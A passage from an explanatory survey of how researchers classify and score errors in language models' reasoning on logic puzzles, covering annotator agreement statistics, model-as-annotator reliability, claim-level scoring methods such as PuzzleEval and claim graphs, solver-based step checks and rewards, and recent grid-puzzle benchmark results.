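The warnings that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave their models for altered riddles worked better. All five models improved, by 7 to 15 puzzles out of 149, which is unlikely to be chance. The type of error may account for the difference. An instruction to read the problem twice and not assume the standard interpretation can help a model that misses a changed detail in a familiar riddle. But when a model has drawn a false conclusion from four interlocking clues, telling it to avoid wrong reasoning helps little, because the warning doesn't give it a better way to combine them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also refined their prompt by adding a rule for each failure they saw on benchmark problems. If those problems included the riddles they later used for scoring, some of the gain came from fitting the prompt to the test.

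## Whether annotators, puzzles and models yield the same error categories

One team derived the nine GridPuzzle subcategories by reading reasoning chains for one kind of puzzle. The subcategories would be more than that team's interpretation if annotators working independently gave the same chains the same labels, researchers studying other tasks arrived at similar categories, and a language model could apply the categories with the same results.

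### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree often without understanding the labels at all. Suppose 70% of steps are error-free, and two people who have read nothing each mark a random 70% of steps as error-free. They agree that a step is fine 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and that it is faulty 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58% of steps. Cohen's kappa measures how far real annotators get beyond that:

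κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the annotators agree on 86% of steps and would agree on 58% by chance, κ = (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.67. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Researchers usually call values above 0.6 substantial and values between 0.2 and 0.4 fair.

The kappa for 86% agreement depends on how often annotators would agree by chance. If 90% of steps are error-free, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.22. Chance agreement falls to 29%, and kappa is 0.80, if annotators choose between the five main GridPuzzle labels at about the frequencies GPT-4o assigned them.

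### How well people agree

For TruthQuest, Mondorf and Plank looked through some responses, settled on six error categories, and hired two students to apply them independently to 360 responses from two Llama 3 models. The students first solved knights-and-knaves puzzles by hand and practised on sample responses. They labelled each response as a whole, answering yes or no for each category. The last three columns give the students' kappa for the small model, the large model, and the large model with worked examples in its prompt.

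| Category | What the response does | 8B | 70B | 70B with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement reproduction | Misquotes a character | 0.49 | −0.01 | – |
| Assuming statements to be true | Ignores the possibility of a lie | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Misunderstanding truth and lies | Has knights lie or knaves tell the truth | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Misunderstanding logical operators | Draws the wrong consequences from a possibly false statement | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
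| Unjustified conclusion | Gives no reason for a conclusion | 0.72 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Unfaithfulness | Contradicts its own earlier conclusion without comment | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The overall kappa is 0.70, but only three of the 17 values in the table are that high. Pooling all the labels could explain the difference. Suppose one error occurs in 90% of responses and another in 10%, and two annotators label responses at random at those rates. They agree 82% of the time in each category, as expected by chance, so kappa is zero. When the categories are pooled, half of all labels are "yes", so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The pooled kappa is above zero because the annotators know which errors are common, even though they can't tell which responses contain them.

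Mondorf and Plank attribute the kappa values near zero to how rarely those errors occur. Each column covers 120 responses. If the two students each marked one response as misquoting a character, but not the same one, they would agree on 118 of the 120 responses, yet kappa would be −0.01. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels, would be 0.98. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which sorts mismatches between a model's written reasoning and the answer it seems to have settled on, reports an AC1 of 0.71 for its human annotators. This is not comparable with the similar figure for TruthQuest because the two studies use different measures.

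TruthQuest's main finding is that the small model made many kinds of mistakes, while the large one mostly misunderstood logical operators. For example, if Pinky is lying when she says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave, three combinations remain possible, and models often failed to work them out. Misunderstanding logical operators is one of the more reliable error categories.

Mishra and colleagues report better agreement in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, which uses multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure. Three annotators labelled the same ten chains, with pairwise kappas of 0.78, 0.81 and 0.86. But those chains contain only about 45 steps and all came from one small model. The categories are also easy to agree on. Of the 131 errors that people marked in the premises of 120 chains, 115 were "misinterpretation".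 That label covers leaving out part of the context, misapplying a rule and making a wrong assumption, so two people can both choose it while disagreeing about what went wrong.

Agreement was much lower in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), where annotators named the pattern of reasoning in a chain rather than an error. The researchers compared two versions of one Qwen model and labelled 34 responses from each. Kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the ordinary one, and rose to 0.48 and 0.19 after relabelling. The researchers conclude that the reasoning model's chains contain clearer signals, but with 34 responses the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.15, so the difference between the versions could be due to chance.

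### Which categories recur

| Fault | GridPuzzle | TruthQuest | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates given information | Hallucination | False statement reproduction | Factual hallucination |
| Gives too little support for a conclusion | Incomplete information | Unjustified conclusion | Conclusion from incomplete premises |
| Draws the wrong inference | Wrong reasoning | Misunderstanding logical operators | Part of misinterpretation |
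| Builds on an earlier error | Error propagation | No category | Conclusion from false premises |
| Depends on the task | Wrong elimination | Misunderstanding truth and lies | Right option letter with the wrong text |

All three taxonomies include misstatement, weak support and bad inference. This is some evidence that the categories don't depend on which team defined them, but almost any taxonomy of reasoning errors would include them, because every argument has premises, a conclusion and a link between them. Some of the GridPuzzle researchers also worked on the legal study, so TruthQuest is the only independent case.

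Wrong elimination is probably characteristic of grid puzzles in general. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), which uses ZebraLogic, lists three error types: misreading the problem, making deductions that don't fit the facts, and "partial deduction", in which the model draws only one conclusion where several are possible.

Categories from other fields can be narrower still. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examines models that predict what a program will do. The researchers grouped similar failed chains and refined the groups until everyone agreed. One failure came from misunderstanding Python's split function. A developer can use a label that specific to decide what to fix, but it has no use on a logic puzzle. GridPuzzle's "wrong reasoning" label can apply to many tasks but is too broad to identify what needs fixing.

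Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested transfer more directly by applying the GridPuzzle scheme to their altered riddles. They renamed the categories, changing "right premise, wrong conclusion" to "deductive failure", for instance, and "error propagation" in a premise to "cascading error". They analysed 50 reasoning chains, ten from each of five open models. Between 46% and 51% of each model's steps were sound, 17% to 19% drew no conclusion, and 25% to 35% reached a wrong one. Fewer than 6% reached a right conclusion from a flawed premise, compared with at most 0.9% on GridPuzzle.

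The mix of wrong conclusions also changed. The catch-all category fell from 63% of wrong conclusions on GridPuzzle to 27–29% on the riddles. Failed elimination rose from 14–20% to at least 33%, which is odd because most riddles have no list of candidates to eliminate.

The five models tested on riddles also have surprisingly similar error profiles. Insufficient evidence accounts for 24% to 27% of each model's premise errors, and unsupported assumptions for 21% to 23%. If each model's ten chains contained 100 flawed premises, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of five such shares by about ten percentage points, not two or three. The scheme can clearly be applied to riddles, but these frequencies need checking before anyone draws conclusions from them.

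*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of published research, gives a wider classification with two axes. The first is the type of reasoning, which can be embodied (dealing with the physical world), informal (intuitive and social judgments) or formal (logic, mathematics and code). The second is the type of failure, which can be fundamental (caused by a model's architecture or training), a limitation in particular applications, or a robustness problem (small changes to a question change the result).

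The survey classifies studies of failures rather than steps in a chain, so it can't replace a taxonomy like GridPuzzle's, but it can suggest causes that a step label leaves out. For example, if a red herring led a model to the wrong method, the error would fall under cognitive biases, which Song and colleagues trace to training data, architecture and human feedback. A step annotator would see only a bad premise. The survey's failure types also overlap, since it describes cognitive biases as both fundamental failures and robustness problems.

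### How well models reproduce the labels

Labelling by hand is slow. The legal annotators needed 30 to 60 minutes to label each chain, while GPT-4o labelled 9,600 TruthQuest responses for about $250. Each research team still had to check whether the model's labels matched human labels.

| Study | Material compared | Agreement between GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|
| GridPuzzle | Steps in 20 chains | 86% |
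| PHANTOM RECALL | Steps in 50 chains | 71% |
| TruthQuest | Six yes-or-no labels per response | κ = 0.34 |
| Legal reasoning | 537 premises in 120 chains | 89%, κ = 0.71 |

Readers can calculate the legal figures in the last row from the study's published counts. If the percentages in the two puzzle studies refer to the five main labels, kappa is about 0.80 for GridPuzzle and 0.6 for the riddles, so differences in chance agreement don't explain the gap.

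The solution table probably helped GPT-4o agree with the human annotators on GridPuzzle. GPT-4o received the puzzle, its solution, the taxonomy and one worked annotation. The human annotators also judged steps against the solution, so much of the 86% agreement may come from both using the same table. A riddle's solution is usually a word or short phrase, which is much less useful for checking intermediate steps. On TruthQuest, the annotation prompt contained the puzzle and the response but no solution. Tyagi and colleagues also carried out the GridPuzzle comparison themselves, which makes it less independent.

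In the legal study, GPT-4o was much better at detecting errors than at classifying them. It often labelled misinterpretations as irrelevant premises or factual hallucinations, and vice versa. Mishra and colleagues therefore gave each type of error its own prompt, used another model call to combine the results, and asked people to compare the explanations as well as the labels. This system caught 115 of the 132 faulty premises, but it also marked 44 of 405 correct ones as faulty, so 28% of its error reports were false alarms.

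Those results depended heavily on the model. With the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash caught about 78% of the faulty premises in one model's chains, and the paper calls it comparable to GPT-4o at identifying errors. But it recognised only about 21% of correct premises and marked the other 79% as faulty. Because it flagged correct and faulty premises at about the same rate, its flags did not help tell them apart, and kappa works out at about zero.

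Two models are less likely to agree on subtler error categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines models whose parameters are stored at lower precision to save memory. Two people who applied its taxonomy agreed with a kappa of 0.906. When two models labelled 600 outputs, they agreed on 71.3% overall and on 90.3% of those with no failure. They agreed on none of the cases of "confidence snowballing", where one early error spreads unnoticed, and on 7.7% of the cases of "overcounting", where a model keeps calculating after it has the right answer. The researchers treat their results for both categories as less certain. The high kappa between people shows that the definitions are usable, but it doesn't validate the 30,000 labels that one of those models produced.

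### Right totals from wrong labels

On TruthQuest, GPT-4o's error labels looked much closer to the students' in overall distribution than they did individually. The correlation between the two sets of error frequencies ranged from 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the model evaluated and the number of characters in the puzzle.

A model and human annotators can find the same number of errors but in different responses, because the model's missed cases and false positives cancel out. Suppose people find an unjustified conclusion in 30 of 100 responses and a model also marks 30, but only 16 are the same. The model has missed 14 cases and wrongly marked 14 others. The two agree on 72 responses, while 58 would be expected by chance, so kappa is 0.33, almost exactly what Mondorf and Plank found.

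Correlation is also a lenient test of whether two distributions match. A model that reported every error twice as often as people did would still correlate perfectly with them. Each TruthQuest correlation compares only six categories, and four of the 12 correlations are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Approximate totals may be enough to identify a model's most common errors. But giving a model feedback on a particular chain, or removing flawed chains from training data, requires the individual labels to be right. Comparing models by their totals is risky too, because an annotator's mistakes may cancel out for one model but not for another.

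*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a model annotator that seemed biased against weak models, reporting a failure called Collapse where people mostly didn't see one. Much of the effect came from faulty test items whose reference answers didn't fit the questions. The models had solved the questions they were given, but the annotator recorded Collapse anyway.

A second round of human labelling tested whether the category was too vague. On the 121 cases where both people gave a definite verdict, their agreement had a kappa of 0.659, while neither person's kappa with the model annotator exceeded 0.094. People could apply the category consistently, so the disagreement came from the model annotator. The researchers write that they would have blamed the category if they had used only one human annotator.

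The same paper found that half of all failures fitted more than one category, so the most common category depended on which test the researchers applied first. Swapping two tests changed the most common category for 11 of 12 models. The prompts for GridPuzzle and *PHANTOM RECALL* give GPT-4o an order of preference for errors that fit several definitions, so some of their error frequencies may also reflect that order.

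Allowing several labels avoids the problem but makes agreement harder to measure. *Beyond True or False* (2026) lists 12 failure modes in models' reports on software vulnerabilities and measures agreement with the Jaccard index. This is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of distinct labels they used between them. If people choose two labels and a model chooses those two and one more, the index is 2/3. GPT-5 scored 0.73 against human labels before the researchers used it to label 2,846 flawed explanations.

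### Taxonomies built by models

A model can also draw up the categories. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each answer, gpt-oss-120b listed what a correct answer needed, checked the response against the list, and wrote a short label for the first major error. The prompt included the reference answer and up to three correct responses from other models, where these existed. The model then grouped the labels into categories, revising the categories as it saw more labels, and assigned each error to one category.

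This method is called ErrorMap, and the resulting set of 17 categories is called ErrorAtlas. The most common category is "missing required element" (15.6%), followed by "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%). On three difficult exam-style datasets, logical reasoning errors made up 35% and missing elements only 8%, so the overall ranking depends heavily on which datasets the researchers included. ErrorMap also examines only wrong answers, so it would miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, such as the chain that put Cal in Oslo without ruling out Ana.

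One example shows how hard it is to choose a single label. The problem is to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers, and the answer is 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite assumed that a was the largest number and tried 12, 11 and 10, but not 9, which was still possible. It found all three orderings but gave only one in its final answer. ErrorMap labelled this "incomplete solution set". ErrorMap's detailed notes also mention the unfinished search. That error came earlier and is a flaw in the reasoning rather than the presentation.

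Most of the validation relied on another model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91% of the error analyses. It also chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time. This second test is easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative may have nothing to do with the error.

Results were less consistent when the set-up changed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analysis prompt, compared 100 pairs of old and new labels by hand, and found that the new label named a different error in 25 of them. Rerunning the analysis on a larger sample with a reworded prompt recovered 88% of the original categories. A smaller model working from half the original sample recovered only 52%, though it found eight of the ten most common ones. They describe error categories as "inherently soft" because a single mistake can have several underlying causes.

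### Errors in long chains

Some categories of error are much rarer than others in reasoning models' long chains of thought, so a random sample may contain too few examples of a rare category to test whether an annotator can recognise it.

*ReasoningLens* (2026) plants errors in reasoning chains so that there are enough examples of each type and the correct label is known in advance. The researchers selected long chains and used GPT-5.4 to discard any that already contained mistakes. GPT-5.4 then chose where to insert errors in the remaining chains, picked the error types from the taxonomy, and rewrote the passages while keeping each chain coherent.

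However, if GPT-5.4 overlooked a mistake in a supposedly clean chain, an annotator's correct detection of it would be counted as a false alarm. And because every planted error comes from the taxonomy, the test can't show that the taxonomy lacks a category. Finding the kinds of error that arise naturally in long chains still requires reading unedited ones.

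## Scoring a reasoning chain claim by claim

Error labels depend on an annotator's view of what went wrong. With puzzles, researchers can avoid much of that judgment by splitting a chain into claims, such as "Cal is from Oslo", and checking whether each one is right. They don't need to compare the chain with a worked solution, which is useful because most puzzles can be solved in several ways. In the Ana-Ben-Cal puzzle, a model can place Ana in Lima before or after it works out Cal's drink.

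### Checking pairs against the solution table

Tyagi and colleagues, who built the GridPuzzle taxonomy, also designed such a score, PuzzleEval. GPT-4o evaluates each chain in three stages. First, it numbers the steps and keeps only what is concluded in each one, dropping repeated clues and earlier results. It then rewrites the conclusions as pairs that are either accepted or rejected, so that "Sam is assigned to the year 2015 but not 2014" becomes "Sam – 2015" and "Sam – not 2014". Finally, it compares each pair with the solution table. A step's score is the share of its pairs that are right, and the chain's score is the average over its steps.

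Suppose a model gets the drinks right in the Ana-Ben-Cal puzzle and then reasons about the cities like this:

| Step | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana drinks tea and the person from Oslo drinks coffee, so Ana is not from Oslo. | Ana – not Oslo (right) | 1 |
| So Cal is from Oslo and Ben is from Lima. | Cal – Oslo (right), Ben – Lima (wrong) | 0.5 |
| So Ana is from Rome, not Lima. | Ana – Rome (wrong), Ana – not Lima (wrong) | 0 |

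The scores for these three steps average 0.5, although the answer is wrong and contradicts the clue that Ana is not from Rome. This average counts each step equally, no matter how many pairs it contains. Pooling the pairs would give two right out of five, or 0.4.

GPT-4-Turbo averaged 0.59 on GridPuzzle but got only 5.1% of the tables right. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors come late in a chain, which would produce a large gap between the two figures. But 0.59 is also less impressive than it looks, because random guesses score well above zero. If each category has four options, a randomly accepted pair is right one time in four and a randomly rejected pair three times in four, so a chain of random claims with equal numbers of each would average 0.5.

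GPT-4o also labelled errors in the same chains using the same solution tables, so the two sets of judgments should roughly agree. The third column below is the share of concluding steps whose conclusion GPT-4o labelled correct.

| Model | PuzzleEval | Right conclusions, from the error labels | Puzzles solved (of 274) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.59 | 73% | 14 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.58 | 32% | 4 |
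| Claude 3 Opus | 0.54 | 58% | 10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.41 | 46% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 27% | 0 |

The two measures are close for Claude, Llama and Mistral but very different for Gemini. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that Gemini scored well on PuzzleEval because its shorter chains had fewer chances for error, but that doesn't explain why two measures of the same chains disagree. More than half of Gemini's sentences repeated a clue or an earlier result, and if GPT-4o failed to remove some of these in the first stage, they would have counted as correct conclusions. Whatever the cause, the near tie between Gemini and GPT-4-Turbo is poor evidence that they reason equally well. The 86% agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators applies to the error labels, not to PuzzleEval.

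PuzzleEval also gives full marks to correct but unjustified guesses. The six-line chain that puts Cal in Oslo without ruling out Ana scores 1, the same as the careful seven-line chain, because every pair in it matches the table. A sound proof by contradiction could score lower than both if GPT-4o reads the proof's temporary assumptions as accepted pairs.

### Claims and the claims they depend on

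PuzzleEval treats a chain as a list of steps and does not account for how they are connected. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) instead turns a chain into a graph, in which each claim is a point and arrows run from the premises of a deduction to its conclusion.

The puzzles come from a collection by the programmer Simon Tatham and are of 21 types, all played on a grid. They include Sudoku and Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees without letting any two tents touch. GPT-5.2 and a pattern-matching program extract the claims from each chain. An executable version of the puzzle then checks claims about placements against the solution and claims about clues against the puzzle itself. It doesn't check claims about the partly filled board, such as "There is already a 4 in column 5", but these averaged less than 15% of the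 total for every model and grid size.

The program cannot find the arrows, so a language model, GPT-5-mini, assigns them. For each claim, it reads the chain up to that point and either picks the earlier claims from which this one was derived or marks the claim as stated without derivation. When a deduction needs a premise that isn't in the chain, the pipeline adds a placeholder for it. For example, the graph of "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" could show that a premise about Ana is missing. The missing premise doesn't make the claim about Cal an error, because the program checks only whether the claim is true. The pipeline treats proofs by contradiction more fairly than PuzzleEval does, because it doesn't count a supposition as an error if the chain explicitly refutes it.

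The graph can also show where a chain first goes wrong. A claim's depth is the number of arrows on the longest path to it from a claim that the model simply stated. First-error depth is the depth of the earliest false claim. If a model writes "Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo", the clue has depth 0 and the false conclusion has depth 1. The first-error depth is therefore 1, no matter how many other clues the model copied out first. If the model correctly derives that Ana is not from Oslo (depth 1) and that Cal is from Oslo (depth 2), then wrongly concludes from this that Cal drinks water, the first-error depth is 3.

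Berdoz and colleagues gave four models five puzzles of each type at each of four difficulty levels, or 105 puzzles per level.

| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 solved 88 of the trivial puzzles and 6 of the hard ones, and four of those six were Sudokus. Some of the other results are hard to explain by difficulty. GPT-5 solved none of the five easy Sudokus but all five normal ones. It also failed all five trivial puzzles of a type called Rect but solved all five easy ones. Malformed answers counted as wrong, so formatting may account for some of these failures. But GPT-5 solved at least one normal puzzle in 14 of the 21 types, and in 13 of those it solved at most one hard puzzle.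 Formatting alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent drop.

These are final-answer scores. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5 usually don't release the full chains, so Berdoz and colleagues built graphs only for the three open models. They analysed only Tents in detail, comparing ten failed chains with 35 successful ones on puzzles of the same sizes. In the failed chains, 78% of the checked claims were true, compared with 90% in the successful ones. The first error came at about half the depth, relative to the size of the graph. Ten failed chains are too few for precise figures, but they confirm that a chain can fail even when most of its checked claims are true.

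### The efficiency score

Berdoz and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a chain that heads for the solution from one that wanders. Their efficiency score imagines one unit of "logical mass" divided equally among the claims that the model simply stated. The mass flows along the arrows to the conclusions and splits equally wherever a claim has several arrows leaving it. Let m(v) be the total mass that passes through claim v, and p(v) be m(v) divided by the sum over all claims. The entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) measures how evenly the flow is spread. The efficiency score is then

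η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the number of claims needed to write out the solution. The numerator is zero when every claim carries the same share of the flow.

In a small chain, the stated claims A and B together give C, and C gives D. The solution consists of C and D. A and B carry half a unit each, while C and D carry a full unit each, so the shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. With natural logarithms, H is 1.330, log 4 is 1.386 and log 2 is 0.693. The score is (1.386 − 1.330) / (1.386 − 0.693), or about 0.08. If the model also derives from C a claim E that it never uses, the flow out of C splits and the score falls to about 0.05, as intended, because E contributes nothing to the solution.

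However, the formula gives a single straight chain of reasoning a score of zero. If A gives B, B gives C and C gives D, every claim carries one full unit, so the flow is perfectly even and the entropy is as high as possible. This contradicts Berdoz and colleagues' description of low entropy as a sign that the reasoning follows a single path. The formula instead gives higher scores to reasoning in which many stated claims converge on a few conclusions.

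A chain with a gap can therefore outscore a complete one. The careful seven-line chain for the Ana-Ben-Cal puzzle contains ten distinct claims (four clues and six deductions). Six of the ten state the solution, and the chain's efficiency is about 0.08. The six-line chain that never rules out Ana also has ten claims, counting a placeholder for the missing premise, but its efficiency is about 0.14. Such small structural differences matter less in real graphs, which are much larger. The successful Tents chains in the comparison above average 168 claims. Even so, the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

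Across 85 successful Tents chains, efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05) and a modest one with the share of true claims (about 0.35). Length predicted the share of true claims better than efficiency did, with a correlation of −0.67 for the number of claims in the graph and −0.58 for the number of tokens. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to harder puzzles, which produce longer chains with more errors. But longer chains also had more false claims among puzzles of the same size.

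Efficiency values from different analyses can't always be compared. The three models averaged between 0.82 and 0.95 when the pipeline included the final answer's claims in the graph, and 0.14 or 0.15 when it didn't.

### "Consistent so far" and "follows"

A reasoning chain can get every deduction right and still give the wrong final answer. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the chain correctly concludes that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, but the final answer swaps their jobs. They attribute such failures to steps that go unchecked as the model writes them.

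In the SymStep system, the model makes one claim per turn in a fixed form, such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat", and a program called a constraint propagator checks it. The propagator keeps a list of possible values for every cell. After accepting that Cal is from Oslo, it removes Oslo from Ana's and Ben's lists. If a list shrinks to one value, it fills in that cell and then removes the value from the other lists. If a claim would leave a cell with no possible value, the propagator rejects the claim and reports the contradiction.

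The lists start with every value in them, so the check doesn't use the clues. "Ana drinks water" would pass as an opening claim, even though the first clue is that she drinks tea. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the propagator guarantees only that a claim is consistent with the claims accepted so far, not that it follows from the clues, so a made-up claim can get through.

Ali and colleagues, whose solver labels steps as valid, novel or contradictory, do use the clues. The tests differ in what they accept at the start of an Ana-Ben-Cal chain:

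| Test | "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" | "Ana drinks water" |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the solution table (PuzzleEval, claim graphs) | Pass | Fail |
| Consistent with the claims accepted so far (SymStep) | Pass | Pass |
| Follows from the rules and all the clues (Ali and colleagues) | Pass | Fail |
| Follows from the reason given | Fail | Fail |

If a puzzle has only one solution, its clues entail every true claim about its cells, so checking a claim against all the clues gives the same result as looking it up in the solution table.

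To test the inference itself, a solver would have to use only the reasons that the step gives. A claim graph records these reasons as arrows, but Berdoz and colleagues don't check the arrows with a program.

SymStep's results are also weak evidence about how well the model deduces. With Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, SymStep solved 28 of 35 small ZebraLogic puzzles, and 34 when the program also named the open cell with the fewest remaining values as a hint. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved none. That zero is hard to believe for puzzles with two or three houses, since GPT-4o mini solved about a third of similarly small puzzles in *MultiZebraLogic*. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a parser problem affected their baseline scores for a larger model, Claude Sonnet, and a similar problem may have affected the Haiku baseline.

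On six puzzles attempted three times each, the model solved every puzzle every time with hints alone. With contradictions reported but no hints, it solved 72% of attempts, and the failures came from repeating the same steps, not from false claims. The propagator also filled in about 60% of the cells without the model's help. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from telling the model where to look next.

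### Rewarding new deductions

Ali and colleagues use their solver during training. Their reward combines the final answer with the solver's verdicts on the steps:

R = B + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × P

B = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

P = 0.40 × novel + 0.30 × consistent − 0.15 × contradictory

Here "parsed" and "format" reward output that the solver can read, "novel" rewards new deductions, and "consistent" rewards steps that can all be true together with the final answer. If each signal runs from 0 to 1, a correct table earns 1.55 with perfect steps and 0.85 with no credit for its steps. A wrong table with perfect steps earns only 0.60, so good steps can't make up for a wrong answer.

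In this experiment, discouraging contradictions without also rewarding novelty lowered accuracy. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 67.28% of ZebraLogic test puzzles after training that rewarded its answers but not its steps, 73.71% with the full reward, and 61.42% when the novelty term was removed. Removing that term also lengthened its successful chains from an average of 22 steps to 35. A model can pass a consistency check without making progress because restating what is already known never causes a contradiction.

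A high share of valid steps doesn't guarantee a right answer either. After training with the full reward, 99% of the readable formal steps were valid in both the successful and the failed chains. The failed chains averaged 9 steps, so many of them may have ended before the table was filled in.

Mistranslated clues are another possible cause. The solver works from the model's own translation of the clues into logic. Suppose the model translates "Ben is not from Oslo" as "Ben is from Oslo". The four clues still have exactly one solution, in which Ben is from Oslo and drinks coffee. The solver would not flag an error, and it would count every step towards that wrong table as valid.

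### How well current models solve grid puzzles

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku and Nurikabe, in which the solver shades cells to form islands. The puzzles come from a Japanese online community where people share puzzles but rarely post solutions. A program can check the board after every move and report which rule is broken and where, such as a repeated number in a Sudoku row.

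A wrong digit in a Sudoku may not repeat any number in its row, column or box, so the board can pass the benchmark's check long after the puzzle has become impossible to finish. This check, too, shows only that the board is "consistent so far". *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), Approximate Labs' announcement of the test, therefore goes too far in claiming that the check shows whether the reasoning process stays valid. The benchmark's headline scores also count only solved puzzles.

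Models either answered in one go or made moves step by step with access to the checker. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 27.0% of the 300 puzzles in one go. On a subset of 84 puzzles, it solved 20.2% in one go and 56.0% with the checker. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved much less on the same 84, from 28.6% to 33.3%. About half of the puzzles were not solved by any model in either mode.

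In the one-go test, 35% of GPT-5.2's requests failed without returning an answer, usually after two to three hours, and counted as unsolved. It solved about 42% of the puzzles it answered. With the checker, some of its successes may have come more from trial and error than from deduction. Approximate Labs describes one puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved after 214 tool calls and 62 restarts. Waugh ran each test only once and has no human scores for comparison.

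These results date from March 2026, and newer models do much better on some hard puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they attempted on each benchmark. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of 50 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme and all 50 hard puzzles of another type, Snowflake. It used about 50,800 tokens per Sudoku and 3,800 per Snowflake puzzle. It reached the output limit on 14 of the Sudokus, so its score might have been higher with a larger limit. When Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models returned a wrong Sudoku answer, it usually broke a row, column or box rule.

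For logic grid puzzles like Ana-Ben-Cal, the best recent results come from models that pass the clues to a solver. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* reports 97.9% on ZebraLogic. It also introduces ZebraExtreme, a set of larger puzzles, and the open model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of them with a solver's help. Scores on mixed puzzle collections are less informative about deduction. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol leads *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a set of human-written puzzles, with 74.8% to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.1%, but GPT-6.1 Sol does best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes.

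### Getting claims out of free text

A program can check "Cal – Oslo" without error, but only after a grader has extracted that claim from the chain. Models write sentences such as "that leaves Rome for Ben" or "so it must be the other one", and the grader has to work out who and what these sentences refer to. Even a small misunderstanding can affect every claim. For example, some models number the rows of a grid from 0 and others from 1, so Berdoz and colleagues first have a language model decide which convention a chain uses. If it chose wrongly, the grader would check true claims against the neighboring row.

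Berdoz and colleagues tested their extraction more thoroughly than most. They ran it three times on the same chains and, for each pair of runs, divided the number of distinct claims found in both by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.98 for a chain by Qwen3, 0.89 for one by Kimi K2 and 0.79 for one by DeepSeek V3.2. They also inspected 200 of the deductions that GPT-5-mini had identified and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. This seriously limits the use of the arrows to find gaps in the reasoning, because a premise missing from the graph may still be in the chain.

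The choice of extractor also affects the scores. Berdoz and colleagues put the variation in efficiency across six extractors at 1.9%, but their detailed results vary more. Qwen3's chains scored 0.15 with GPT-5.2 as the extractor and 0.29 with Qwen3 itself. The paper reports no sign that extractors favour their own model family. The other models' scores mostly support this, but the Qwen3 result is a reason for caution.

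SymStep, like Ali and colleagues, avoids this problem by having the model write its claims in a form a program can read. However, the format can change the model's accuracy. When Ali and colleagues asked untrained models to add a formal statement to each step, accuracy on knights-and-knaves puzzles fell for all four models, from 53% to 19% in the worst case. On ZebraLogic, it rose for three of the four. A score for chains written in a required format therefore may not apply to chains the same model writes freely.

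The solver also can't parse some formal steps, and Ali and colleagues calculate the share of valid steps only among those it can. In one version of their training, without rewards for novelty or penalties for contradictions, 95% of the parsed steps in successful chains were valid, but the solver could parse only 69% of the formal steps, so only about 66% were known to be valid. The solver checks only the formal half of each step, so it can't detect errors in the English half.

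## How well language models locate the first error

A program can check a step such as "Cal – Oslo" against a solution table, but proofs and medical arguments have no such table, so researchers often use a language model to check them. In the usual task, called error localisation, the model reads a problem and a numbered chain of steps, then names the first step that contains an error or answers that there is none. It gets credit only for naming exactly the right step.

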